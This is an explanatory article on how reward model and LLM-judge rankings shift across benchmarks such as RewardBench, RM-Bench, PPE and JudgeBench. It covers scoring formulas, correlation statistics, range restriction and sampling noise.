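# How reward model rankings change with the way they are evaluated

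## What reward model leaderboards measure

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and a response and rates the quality of the response with a number. Developers use these numbers to train language models, such as the ones behind chatbots, and to choose among their outputs. Several research groups publish benchmarks for reward models, which are fixed sets of prompts with responses that have already been labelled as better or worse. A model's score is, roughly, the share of cases in which it gives the better response the higher number, and a leaderboard sorts models by that score. A model's position depends on the model itself, but also on which items the benchmark contains, who labelled them and how the score is calculated.

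### From preferences to a score

Most reward models begin as language models. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual training method. Human labellers see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers copy a language model, give it a final layer that outputs a single number, and train the copy on the marked pairs until the preferred ("chosen") response tends to get a higher number than the "rejected" one.

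The training rule comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The right-hand form shows that the probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to every score changes no probability. Training minimises the average of log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)) over all pairs. Each term shrinks as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

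*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat, with their scores from a public reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B. The correct answer says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and it scores 4.48. A copy with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false, scores 4.47. If we treat these as Bradley-Terry scores, the correct answer has a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.01), or 50.2%, of being preferred. A longer version of the false answer scores 4.66, and against that one the correct answer's probability drops to 45.5%. The training losses on the two pairs would be 0.688 and 0.787, while a model with no preference would have a loss of 0.693. A benchmark is much cruder than the loss, giving a full point for the first pair and nothing for the second, although the model was close to indifferent both times.

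Developers use a finished reward model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The second use, best-of-N selection, does not change the policy's weights. The policy writes N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested best-of-N selection with N = 16.

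Best-of-N and PPO use different information from a reward model. Best-of-N needs only the order of the responses to a single prompt, so multiplying every score by ten would not change its choices. PPO weighs the reward against a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so the same multiplication changes what the policy learns unless the training code rescales the rewards. An accuracy benchmark measures only the order, so it matches best-of-N more closely than it matches training. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work in which the spread of a reward model's scores, as well as its accuracy, affected the outcome of RLHF.

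### Scalar reward models and LLM judges

A model trained in this way is a scalar reward model, which takes a response and outputs a single number. An LLM judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to evaluate responses in words. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three set-ups: the judge can compare two answers and name the better one or declare a tie, grade a single answer, or grade an answer against a reference solution. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls scalar reward models discriminative and LLM judges generative, and ranks both in a single table, where GPT-4o, an LLM judge, took first place.

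Direct preference optimization (DPO) is an in-between case. It trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the trained policy implicitly defines a reward, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and its starting point assign to response y given prompt x, and β is a constant. The full expression has another term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. Lambert and colleagues put classifiers, DPO models and judges on one leaderboard.

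Evaluating a judge requires more decisions than evaluating a scalar model. A scalar model scores each response alone, so the order of presentation cannot affect it, and exact ties are rare. A judge may favour whichever answer comes first, declare a tie, or give a different verdict on a second run, and evaluators must decide how to score these cases. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tested each judge in two ways, having it pick the best of four responses and having it rate each response from 1 to 10, and reported the better result. The stated aim was to give judges their best chance. Scalar models can be run only one way, so they had no second result to choose from. When rating, judges often gave several responses the same mark, and a correct response that tied for first place with one other earned half a point.

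### Eight test sets and their labels

Most of the evidence on reward model rankings comes from eight test sets. They differ most in who or what decided which response is better.

Two of these benchmarks use human votes. PPE Preference is one half of Preference Proxy Evaluations, which Frick, Li and colleagues introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). It contains 16,038 comparisons by 6,120 people from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. MT-Bench is smaller and more controlled. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six models and had 58 expert labellers, mostly graduate students, compare them. MT-Bench is better known as a test of chatbots, but the votes can also be used to test judges. Two labellers agreed on 81% of the votes that were not ties, so another expert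 would disagree with about one in five of these labels.

Other benchmarks use questions with checkable answers. For PPE Correctness, Frick and colleagues took prompts from five existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, sampled 32 responses to each prompt from one language model, and used each test's own checking program to mark them right or wrong. They dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct, with exceptions for tests that had few usable prompts. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach. GPT-4o wrote both responses in each of its 350 pairs, and the set includes only questions that GPT-4o answered sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly. Tan and colleagues reasoned that a model which cannot reliably answer a question will also struggle to tell its own right answers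 from its wrong ones. Using one model for both responses also keeps their style similar, but Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the set may be unfairly hard for GPT-4o itself.

RM-Bench also tests whether a reward model still prefers the correct response when the incorrect one has a fancier style. Its code labels come from unit tests and its mathematics labels from known answers. Human annotators checked the chat labels, and in the safety part the prompt determines whether the right behaviour is to help or to refuse. Liu and colleagues then rewrote each correct and each incorrect response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. This gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is "easy" when the correct response has the fancier style, "normal" when the styles match and "hard" when the incorrect response has the fancier style. A model that scored responses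 only on style and guessed when the styles matched would get 100% on easy comparisons, 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones, for an average of 50%, the same as random guessing. At least one real reward model came close to this on some hard comparisons. On the chat prompts, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 preferred a concise correct answer to a detailed incorrect one in only 3.8% of cases.

RMB's labels came from a language model, GPT-4, which graded every response on a five-point scale. Zhou and colleagues then paired responses with different grades. When people compared a sample of the pairs, their ordering matched GPT-4's in 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. A reward model that always agreed with people would therefore score well below the maximum on RMB.

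Both RewardBench sets combine several kinds of comparison. Lambert and colleagues built the first from 23 subsets, including comparisons of working code with buggy code, refusals with harmful replies, and a strong model's answers with a weak model's. For the second, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from unpublished conversations between users and chatbots, and compared one correct response with three incorrect ones. The source of its labels varies by domain. For factuality, two language models had to agree on which response was accurate. For instruction following, a program checked whether the response obeyed a constraint such as avoiding the letter "u". For mathematics, the researchers reviewed every item by hand.

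| Benchmark | Number of items | Source of labels | Test format | Chance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | Earlier datasets and planted errors, with human verification | Higher score for the better of two | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | By domain: agreement of two LLMs, checking programs, human review | Pick the one correct response of four; a separate rule for 102 prompts with several correct answers | 25% |
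| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, nine comparisons each | Unit tests, known answers, human annotators | Pairs with matched and mismatched styles | 50% |
| RMB | 17,131 pairs and 3,786 lists | GPT-4 grades | Pairs; lists in which one winner must beat at least two losers | 50% for pairs, a third or less for lists |
| PPE Preference | 16,038 pairs | Votes of Chatbot Arena users | Pairs, without ties | 50% |
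| PPE Correctness | 2,555 prompts, 32 responses each | Checking programs | Five pairs per prompt; best of up to 32 | 50% for pairs; for best-of-N, the share of correct responses |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | Known answers and test programs | Pairs, which judges see in both orders | 50% for a scalar model, less for a guessing judge |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions, about 3,000 votes | 58 expert labellers | Agreement with the votes | 33% with ties, 50% without |

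Two of the papers give inconsistent sizes. The introduction to *RMB* gives over 18,000 pairs, but the paper's category counts add up to 17,131. *RM-Bench* lists 129 chat prompts in its table of statistics and 183 in its text, and the published chat percentages fit 183. The total of 1,327 uses the figure of 129.

What a given percentage means depends on the benchmark's chance score. A score of 60% is a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score on RewardBench, but almost half of the way on RewardBench 2.

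JudgeBench is an exception because it shows each pair to a judge twice, in both orders, and counts contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that flips a coin each time is right both times only 25% of the time, and one that always picks the first answer scores zero. If the judge may also declare ties and guesses evenly among the three verdicts, it passes in three of the nine possible combinations, since one correct verdict plus one tie counts as correct. A guessing judge reaches 50% only if it guesses once and keeps that verdict when the order is reversed. JudgeBench uses this 50% baseline when it describes strong models such as GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing. A judge that scores 55% is therefore well above the 25% expected from separate coin flips. The chance baseline for RMB's lists also depends on how the judge guesses. A scalar model with random scores puts the winner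 above two losers a third of the time, while a judge that flips a coin for each comparison does so a quarter of the time.

### What the public leaderboards list

The Allen Institute for AI no longer accepts entries to the original RewardBench leaderboard. It started in 2024 with more than 80 models, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, counted 166 a year later. Its successor, RewardBench 2, ranks models by the plain average of their scores in six domains. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, part of a database of test results, covers 188 models on 1,824 items and lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

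Reward model rankings rarely include error bars. The notes to the RewardBench 2 leaderboard define the domain scores and their average but don't mention a margin of error. The rankings in the RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and RMB papers give every score to a tenth of a percentage point, with no interval. The Stanford database includes each model's result on each item, which is enough to calculate how uncertain a score is.

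### Measuring agreement between rankings

When two benchmarks score the same models, three statistics commonly describe how well the results agree. Each ranges from −1 to 1.

Pearson correlation works on the scores themselves. For scores xᵢ and yᵢ with means x̄ and ȳ,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Pearson's r equals 1 when the models' scores on two benchmarks, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line. Spearman's rho is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores. Without ties it simplifies to ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(n(n² − 1)), where dᵢ is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of models that both benchmarks put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

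Malik and colleagues give scores on several benchmarks for 17 reward models that they trained themselves. Five of these show how the statistics can part company:

| Model | RewardBench 2 | Rank | RM-Bench | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (from Llama 8B Instruct) | 72.6 | 1 | 70.1 | 2 |
| B (from Llama 8B Instruct) | 72.1 | 2 | 71.2 | 1 |
| C (from Tulu 8B RL) | 68.5 | 3 | 69.1 | 3 |
| D (from Tulu 8B SFT, low-scoring) | 41.4 | 4 | 56.4 | 4 |
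| E (from Tulu 8B SFT, low-scoring) | 22.1 | 5 | 50.7 | 5 |

The benchmarks disagree about which model is best, even though their Pearson correlation is 0.995, which most readers would take as near-perfect agreement. That disagreement matters to a developer choosing a single model. Such a swap is called a rank reversal. It lowers Spearman's rho slightly, because two models are off by one rank each, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. It lowers Kendall's tau more, because one of the ten pairs changes order, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

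The Pearson correlation is high mostly because of D and E, two of the models that the researchers deliberately made bad by reversing the preference labels in training. Any sensible benchmark will put them far below the rest. Without them, the Pearson correlation among A, B and C falls to 0.79, and tau is 0.33. Statisticians call this effect range restriction, and it matters because people who consult a leaderboard are usually choosing among the good models. The reversed order of A and B may mean very little, because they share a base model, training data, learning rate and number of training epochs, which makes them nearly the same model.

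Judges call for one more measure, because the usual question about a judge is how often its verdicts match the reference labels. Raw agreement flatters a judge when chance alone would produce many matches. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of verdicts that match the labels, and p_e, the chance agreement, is the share that would match by luck alone. In the MT-Bench data, GPT-4 as a pairwise judge agreed with the human experts on 85% of votes when Zheng and colleagues left out ties, and on 66% when they kept them. If chance agreement is 50% without ties and 33% with them, kappa is roughly 0.70 and 0.49, respectively. These values are approximate because p_e depends on how often each rater uses each label. A reader needs to know how a study treated ties before comparing its agreement figure with another study's.

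### Four reasons a rank can move

The simplest reason is that the tests have few items. In the ranking that accompanied the release of RewardBench 2, eight models score between 75.3 and 76.7. The six domains count equally and the instruction-following domain has only 160 prompts, so a single prompt there shifts the overall score by a tenth of a point. The gap between the best and worst of the eight equals about thirteen such prompts, and another 160 prompts of the same kind could well reorder them. The problem is worse for subsets. JudgeBench has only 42 coding pairs, so each is worth 2.4 points of the coding score. A larger test set would fix this problem but not the other three.

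Benchmarks also measure different things. PPE Preference scores a model on how often it agrees with Chatbot Arena voters, so if those voters like long, well-formatted answers, a model gains by favouring such answers too. The same preference lowers a model's score on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench. If two models swap ranks between these benchmarks, neither ranking is necessarily wrong.

Scoring choices can also change the order of models, even when every individual verdict stays the same. RewardBench averages over its sections, so one of its 358 Chat prompts carries about four times the weight of a typical prompt among the 1,431 in Reasoning. The original formula also included a set of older preference tests at half weight. Other scoring choices include whether a model has to prefer the correct response over one wrong response or three, how much credit a tie earns, and which of two prompts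 a judge receives. Each of these choices is reasonable, but a different choice could be equally reasonable in another benchmark.

Leaderboard readers should worry most about training fitted to the benchmark, because it raises a score without a matching gain in quality. This can happen through contamination, when test material gets into the training data. It can also happen with clean data, if developers keep adjusting a model and release whichever version scores best on the public test. Liu and colleagues at Skywork observe that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench either derive from one base model or were trained on very similar data. That does not prove contamination, but anything in the shared material that happens to suit RewardBench would have raised all 16 scores.

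## The same models scored on different benchmarks

A reward model that is good in general should rank about the same on every sensible benchmark. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI provide a broad test of this. They published the scores of 24 earlier Bradley-Terry reward models on seven benchmarks for comparison with their new V2 series. The table below converts the scores of nine of these earlier models into ranks, with an equals sign for ties.

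| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 1 | 3 | 1= | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 3 | 1= | 24 | 23 | 24 | 23 | 24 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 17 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 5 | 1= | 1= | 4 | 16 | 4 | 3 |
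| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 7= | 9 | 8 | 7 | 12= | 24 | 14 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 15 | 14 | 21 | 2 | 22 | 8 | 11= |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 19 | 15 | 5 | 9 | 3= | 10 | 19 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 24 | 23 | 6 | 21 | 1 | 18= | 8= |

INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B ranks first or joint first on five benchmarks and never below third, as a generally good model should. The rank of QRM-Gemma-2-27B varies much more. It is third on RewardBench and joint first on RewardBench 2, but last on PPE Preference, RMB and JudgeBench, and second to last on the other two. On PPE Preference it agrees with the human voters 52.3% of the time, barely better than chance. Starling-RM-34B shows the opposite pattern, ranking last on RewardBench but first on RMB.

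The same table includes a few LLM judges, and their rankings change just as much. GPT-4o would rank 18th among these models on RewardBench, but ahead of all 24 on RMB and on both halves of PPE. It would rank 20th on JudgeBench, though it is at a disadvantage there because it is judging its own responses.

### What a higher RewardBench score predicts

Liu and colleagues plotted the RewardBench scores of 31 open models against their average scores on newer benchmarks. Models that scored higher on RewardBench generally scored higher on the newer benchmarks too. But among the top models, which scored from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench, a higher RewardBench score could come with a higher, lower or similar average on the newer benchmarks.

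As a rough check, the 24 models in the table can be split by their RewardBench scores. Ten score below 90, with an average of 84.7, and fourteen score above 90, with an average of 93.1. If that 8.4-point difference reflected general quality, the second group should also do clearly better on the other six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Spearman's rho with RewardBench | Average of the 10 models below 90 | Average of the 14 models above 90 |
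|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.90 | 55.9 | 71.7 |
| JudgeBench | 0.47 | 61.7 | 63.7 |
| PPE Correctness | 0.46 | 59.3 | 61.1 |
| RM-Bench | 0.35 | 68.4 | 70.4 |
| PPE Preference | 0.16 | 61.1 | 60.9 |
| RMB | 0.04 | 65.2 | 65.8 |

The higher-scoring group's lead on RewardBench clearly carries over only to RewardBench 2. This is not very surprising, since largely the same researchers built both benchmarks and the second covers some of the same material with harder items. On JudgeBench, PPE Correctness and RM-Bench, the higher-scoring group leads by about two points. It has no lead on PPE Preference, so a developer who wanted a model that agrees with Chatbot Arena voters would have learned almost nothing from RewardBench.

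PPE Preference and RMB agree with each other (rho = 0.68) much more than either agrees with RewardBench. Both have labels for overall quality, whereas RewardBench contains many narrower comparisons. But a shared type of label does not guarantee agreement, since PPE Correctness and JudgeBench both rely on checkable answers and have a rho of only 0.51.

Relying on RewardBench alone could mislead a developer comparing three models from one family. Skywork released a reward model built on Google's Gemma-2-27B, and other groups then published variants with a different training loss. Two of these, LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1 and QRM-Gemma-2-27B, score higher on RewardBench (95.0 and 94.4) than Skywork's v0.2 model (94.3). But averaged over all seven benchmarks, Skywork's model scores 71.2, the LDL variant 71.0 and the QRM variant 65.0. Liu and colleagues conclude that changing the loss has brought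 no consistent gains in this family, and they caution that the finding may not extend to others. They have an interest in the comparison because Skywork's model is their own.

A developer's update to a model can also raise its score on one benchmark and lower it on another. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B v0.2 scored higher than the first version on RewardBench (93.1, up from 92.5) but lower on RM-Bench (64.7, down from 71.8). The first version ranked seventh of the 24 models on RM-Bench, and v0.2 ranked last.

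The smallest model in Skywork's V2 series has 0.6 billion parameters and scores 85.2 on RewardBench, which would put it 19th among the 24 older models. But on PPE Preference, PPE Correctness and RMB, it beats all of them, including two with 70 billion parameters. Skywork attributes the strength of the series to better training data, but one would also have to rule out overlap between that data and the benchmarks.

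### Why another study found near-perfect agreement

Malik and colleagues found strong correlations between benchmarks, which seems to contradict the results above. Across the 17 reward models they trained, the Pearson correlation between each pair of five benchmarks ranged from 0.89 (RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference) to 0.98. Judging by these correlations alone, the choice of benchmark would hardly matter.

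Much of the agreement comes from three models that the researchers deliberately made bad as controls for an experiment on PPO training. Two are models D and E in the earlier table, and the third is weaker still. It scores 6.1% on RewardBench 2 and 21.9% on RewardBench, both far below chance. Its preferences are close to backwards, and it ranks last by a wide margin on every benchmark.

Psychologists have a standard formula for how much range restriction lowers a correlation. Let r be the correlation in the full group, and let u be the standard deviation of the scores in the narrower group divided by that in the full group. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the expected correlation in the narrower group is

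$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

The correlation r between RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference scores is 0.89. Removing the three weak models shrinks the standard deviation of the RewardBench 2 scores from 18.1 points to 6.6, a ratio u of 0.36, and the formula then gives an expected correlation of 0.57. The actual correlation among the remaining 14 models is 0.46, but with so few models the difference is too small to be meaningful.

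Five of the remaining models differ from the policy in the PPO experiment, either in their base model or in their training prompts. Malik and colleagues list the other nine separately as strong "on-policy" models because they share the policy's base model and training prompts. These nine are the study's closest match to the similar, decent models a developer might choose among. The next table shows how well RewardBench 2 agrees with the other benchmarks in each group.

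| RewardBench 2 compared with | All 17 models (Pearson) | Without the three weakest (Pearson) | Nine strong on-policy models (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| PPE Correctness | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| PPE Preference | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

Even among these nine similar models, RewardBench 2 still agrees fairly well with the other accuracy benchmarks. Only its agreement with PPE Preference drops to near zero. The best of the nine on RewardBench 2 ranks seventh on PPE Preference, and the top two on PPE Preference rank joint fourth and seventh on RewardBench 2. In Skywork's table, too, RewardBench agreed far better with RewardBench 2 than with human votes.

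However, nine models are too few to show much on their own. A rho of 0.19 from nine models is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.8, and the observed rho would have to reach about 0.7 to rule out zero at the usual 5% level. The nine models are also not independent, since six share a base model and a preference dataset and differ mainly in learning rate and number of epochs. The result is worth taking seriously only because Skywork's 24 models, which come from many developers, give a similar result.

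Range restriction affects those 24 models too. The rho between RewardBench and RewardBench 2 is 0.90 across all 24 and 0.77 among the 14 that score above 90 on RewardBench. Among the top six on RewardBench, it is about −0.1, though six models are far too few to establish a correlation. Malik and colleagues found that the two versions agreed less on other developers' models than on their own. They suggest that outside developers may have fitted their models to the first version.

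### Twenty-one LLM judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the largest comparison of this kind for LLM judges. In March and April 2026, the researchers ran 21 general language models as judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, collecting about 541,000 judgments over 118 runs. Every judge used the same comparison prompt and a sampling temperature of zero, which keeps random variation low. Where possible, the researchers turned off or limited reasoning in models that normally reason at length before answering, so the results may not hold for the same models with full reasoning.

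Norman and colleagues ranked the judges by Cohen's kappa. The table lists eight of the 21 in order of JudgeBench rank, with kappa in brackets.

| Judge | JudgeBench | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 (0.875) | 2 (0.489) | 4 (0.879) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 (0.841) | 1 (0.511) | 1 (0.898) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 5 (0.715) | 17 (0.430) | 10 (0.834) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 (0.633) | 13 (0.440) | 2 (0.886) |
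| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13 (0.545) | 3 (0.486) | 12 (0.826) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 16 (0.372) | 21 (0.376) | 15 (0.798) |
| GPT-4o | 18 (0.309) | 8 (0.451) | 18 (0.745) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 (0.283) | 5 (0.465) | 17 (0.769) |

Eleven of the 21 judges move four or more places between at least one pair of the three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B moves the most, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rises twelve places between the same two. The JudgeBench and RewardBench rankings are similar, with a Spearman's rho of 0.89, but the MT-Bench ranking correlates less with either (0.50 with JudgeBench and 0.51 with RewardBench). MT-Bench is also the only one of the three whose labels are people's votes on open-ended conversations.

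The paper's text differs from its table of ranks in two places. The abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but the table shows 15. The text also puts Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in the top three on all three benchmarks, but the table has Claude Opus 4.6 fourth on RewardBench. Both discrepancies disappear without Claude Sonnet 4, so parts of the text probably describe an earlier set of 20 judges. The gap between third and fourth place on RewardBench is only 0.001, and both judges rank near the top on all three benchmarks.

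The 21 judges score much closer together on MT-Bench than on JudgeBench. Their MT-Bench scores range from 0.376 to 0.511, a spread of 13.5 points of kappa (counting 0.01 as a point), and the average gap between neighbours in the ranking is less than one point. Their JudgeBench scores spread over 60.4 points. Before testing the newest models, Norman and colleagues had predicted that the MT-Bench spread would be at most five points. A few weak judges at the bottom made it wider, and the top ten span 6.5 points. Three generations of OpenAI models score almost the same on MT-Bench but differ widely on JudgeBench. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 score 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench, and 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench.

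The choice of statistic also changes how judges rank, even when the benchmark and the verdicts stay the same. Besides kappa, the study reports raw agreement with the human labels, which it calls exact match. On MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 ranks 6th by exact match but 13th by kappa. The top judge also changes, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 by exact match to Gemini 3.1 Pro by kappa.

Norman and colleagues call the gap between exact match and kappa "kappa deflation" and attribute it to kappa's correction for chance. On MT-Bench, that correction can explain only part of the gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro has an exact match of 84.9% there, which should give a kappa of about 0.77 if chance agreement is one third, but its reported kappa is 0.511. The rest of the gap most likely comes from ties. Exact match leaves out the comparisons that human labellers called a tie, while kappa appears to include them, so kappa falls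 further below exact match for a judge that rarely declares ties. If so, the two rankings differ partly because they cover different comparisons.

The study also tested 17 of the judges for consistency by repeating runs and swapping the order of the two responses. On average, swapping the order changed the verdict on 9.9% of MT-Bench items and 17.3% of JudgeBench items. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench, which helps to explain its fall. When two responses are hard to tell apart, it often seems to choose by position. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts slightly less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

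A judge with consistent verdicts was not necessarily accurate or unbiased. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts on every repeat of MT-Bench, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, the highest of the 17. It also had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges, choosing the response in one position about 69% of the time even though each pair appeared in both orders. On JudgeBench, it ranked 19th by kappa. Length had almost no effect on any of the judges, at least with this one prompt, and the correlation between verdicts and the difference in length stayed below 0.011.

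Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one built on preferences and one on correct answers. Their own correlations support this. JudgeBench and RewardBench, which are of the same kind, correlate at 0.89, so a second benchmark of that kind would add little.

### Tests of social bias and individual preferences

The benchmarks so far are all designed to measure whether a model can tell better answers from worse ones. Two newer groups of tests measure things that a general leaderboard is not meant to cover.

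Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, converted existing datasets on safety, ethics and stereotypes into pairs of responses and ran 27 models on them. Of the 27 models, 24 had RewardBench scores, which ranged from 47.8 to 95.0. In some datasets, one response in each pair is correct, such as a safe reply paired with an unsafe one, or an action that follows a social norm paired with one that breaks it. On these datasets, models with higher RewardBench scores tended to have higher average accuracy (rho = 0.80).

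Range restriction affects these correlations too. Eleven of the 24 models are DPO policies, and the other 13 are dedicated reward models. Among those 13, the rho of 0.80 falls to 0.48, which is no longer statistically significant. The correlation with the safety dataset holds up better, at 0.70. The five models studied in depth all score above 83 on RewardBench, but their order changes from one dataset to the next. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the highest of the five on RewardBench, does not come first on any of the three datasets with right answers. Eurus-RM-7B scores lowest of the five on both RewardBench and safety but highest on social norms, at 95.1%.

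The relationship between RewardBench scores and stereotype preferences depends on the group being stereotyped. The StereoSet dataset gives a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of a short text. Models with higher RewardBench scores preferred the anti-stereotypical continuation more often when the text was about race (rho 0.56) or religion (0.52). The correlation for gender was negative but not statistically significant (−0.37). An overall stereotype score averages over these differences and correlates with RewardBench at only 0.14.

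Even for race and religion, the relationship between RewardBench scores and avoiding stereotypes may not reflect quality as RewardBench measures it. Both relationships disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models only within the same base-model family. Newer families score higher and avoid these stereotypes more often, but within a family, higher-scoring models don't avoid them more often than lower-scoring ones.

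Two tests of the same bias can also give different results. On Winogender, which changes only the pronoun in a sentence about someone's job, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 shows almost no preference between male and female versions. On StereoSet, it has the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models and chooses the stereotypical continuation in about two thirds of the gender pairs. The results can differ because Winogender measures whether a model favours one gender overall, while StereoSet measures whether it prefers sentences that fit a stereotype.

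The model that ranks best at avoiding stereotypes can also rank worst at staying on topic. InternLM2-7B-reward was the only one of the five models that preferred anti-stereotypical continuations overall. But when choosing between a stereotypical continuation that fit the text and an unrelated sentence, it chose the unrelated sentence 56% of the time. The other four models chose the continuation that fit in 87% to 95% of pairs.

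The second group of tests does not assume that one response is best for everyone. To build *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four responses to each of 1,097 tasks, in styles that differ in features such as formality, length and technical detail. They then had a model write a new prompt for each response, one that makes that response the most suitable of the four. For example, a short formal answer suits a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while a long casual one suits a request to explain it at a workshop for teenagers. A reward model can do well only if its ranking of the four responses changes with the prompt.

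The order at the top of the leaderboard changes on RMGAP. On RewardBench 2, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B 84.1 to 78.4. On RMGAP, the Qwen version leads 49.2% to 46.6% when picking the best of four and 70.0% to 68.0% on pairs. Both models come from the same V2 series, so their base models are a likely reason for the difference. Two older models, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, rank third and fourth of the four on both benchmarks.

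No model does well on RMGAP. The best of the 24 set-ups, a much larger Qwen model that ranks all four responses at once, picks the right one 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and Zhou and Li acknowledge that rankings might change with text written by people. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) goes further by grading responses against criteria specific to a user. It also reports 95% confidence intervals to check that its rankings are not due to sampling variation.

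### How much of the movement is noise

If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, its score has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/n). Comparing this error with the spread of scores between models shows whether a benchmark can distinguish them.

JudgeBench does badly by this measure. With 350 pairs and a typical score of 63%, the standard error is 2.6 points, while the standard deviation of the scores of Skywork's 24 models is 2.8 points. If luck affected each model independently, it would account for about four fifths of the variance between them. The true share is smaller, because all the models are scored on the same pairs and an unusually hard set lowers every score. Even so, most of the middle of the ranking is probably unreliable, since ranks 8 to 18 cover less than two points. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes another JudgeBench set of 270 pairs, with responses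 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Combining the two sets would reduce the standard error to 1.9 points, which is still large compared with these gaps.

PPE Preference has 16,038 pairs, which give a standard error of 0.4 points, while the scores of the 24 models have a standard deviation of 2.6 points. RMB is also large, with a standard error below one point and scores that range from 53.4 to 72.0. These two benchmarks disagree most with RewardBench, and random error in the choice of test items therefore cannot explain their low correlations with it, 0.16 and 0.04. The correlations are also uncertain because they are based on only 24 models. A rho of 0.16 is compatible with a true value between about −0.3 and 0.5, but not with a value close to the 0.90 between RewardBench and RewardBench 2.

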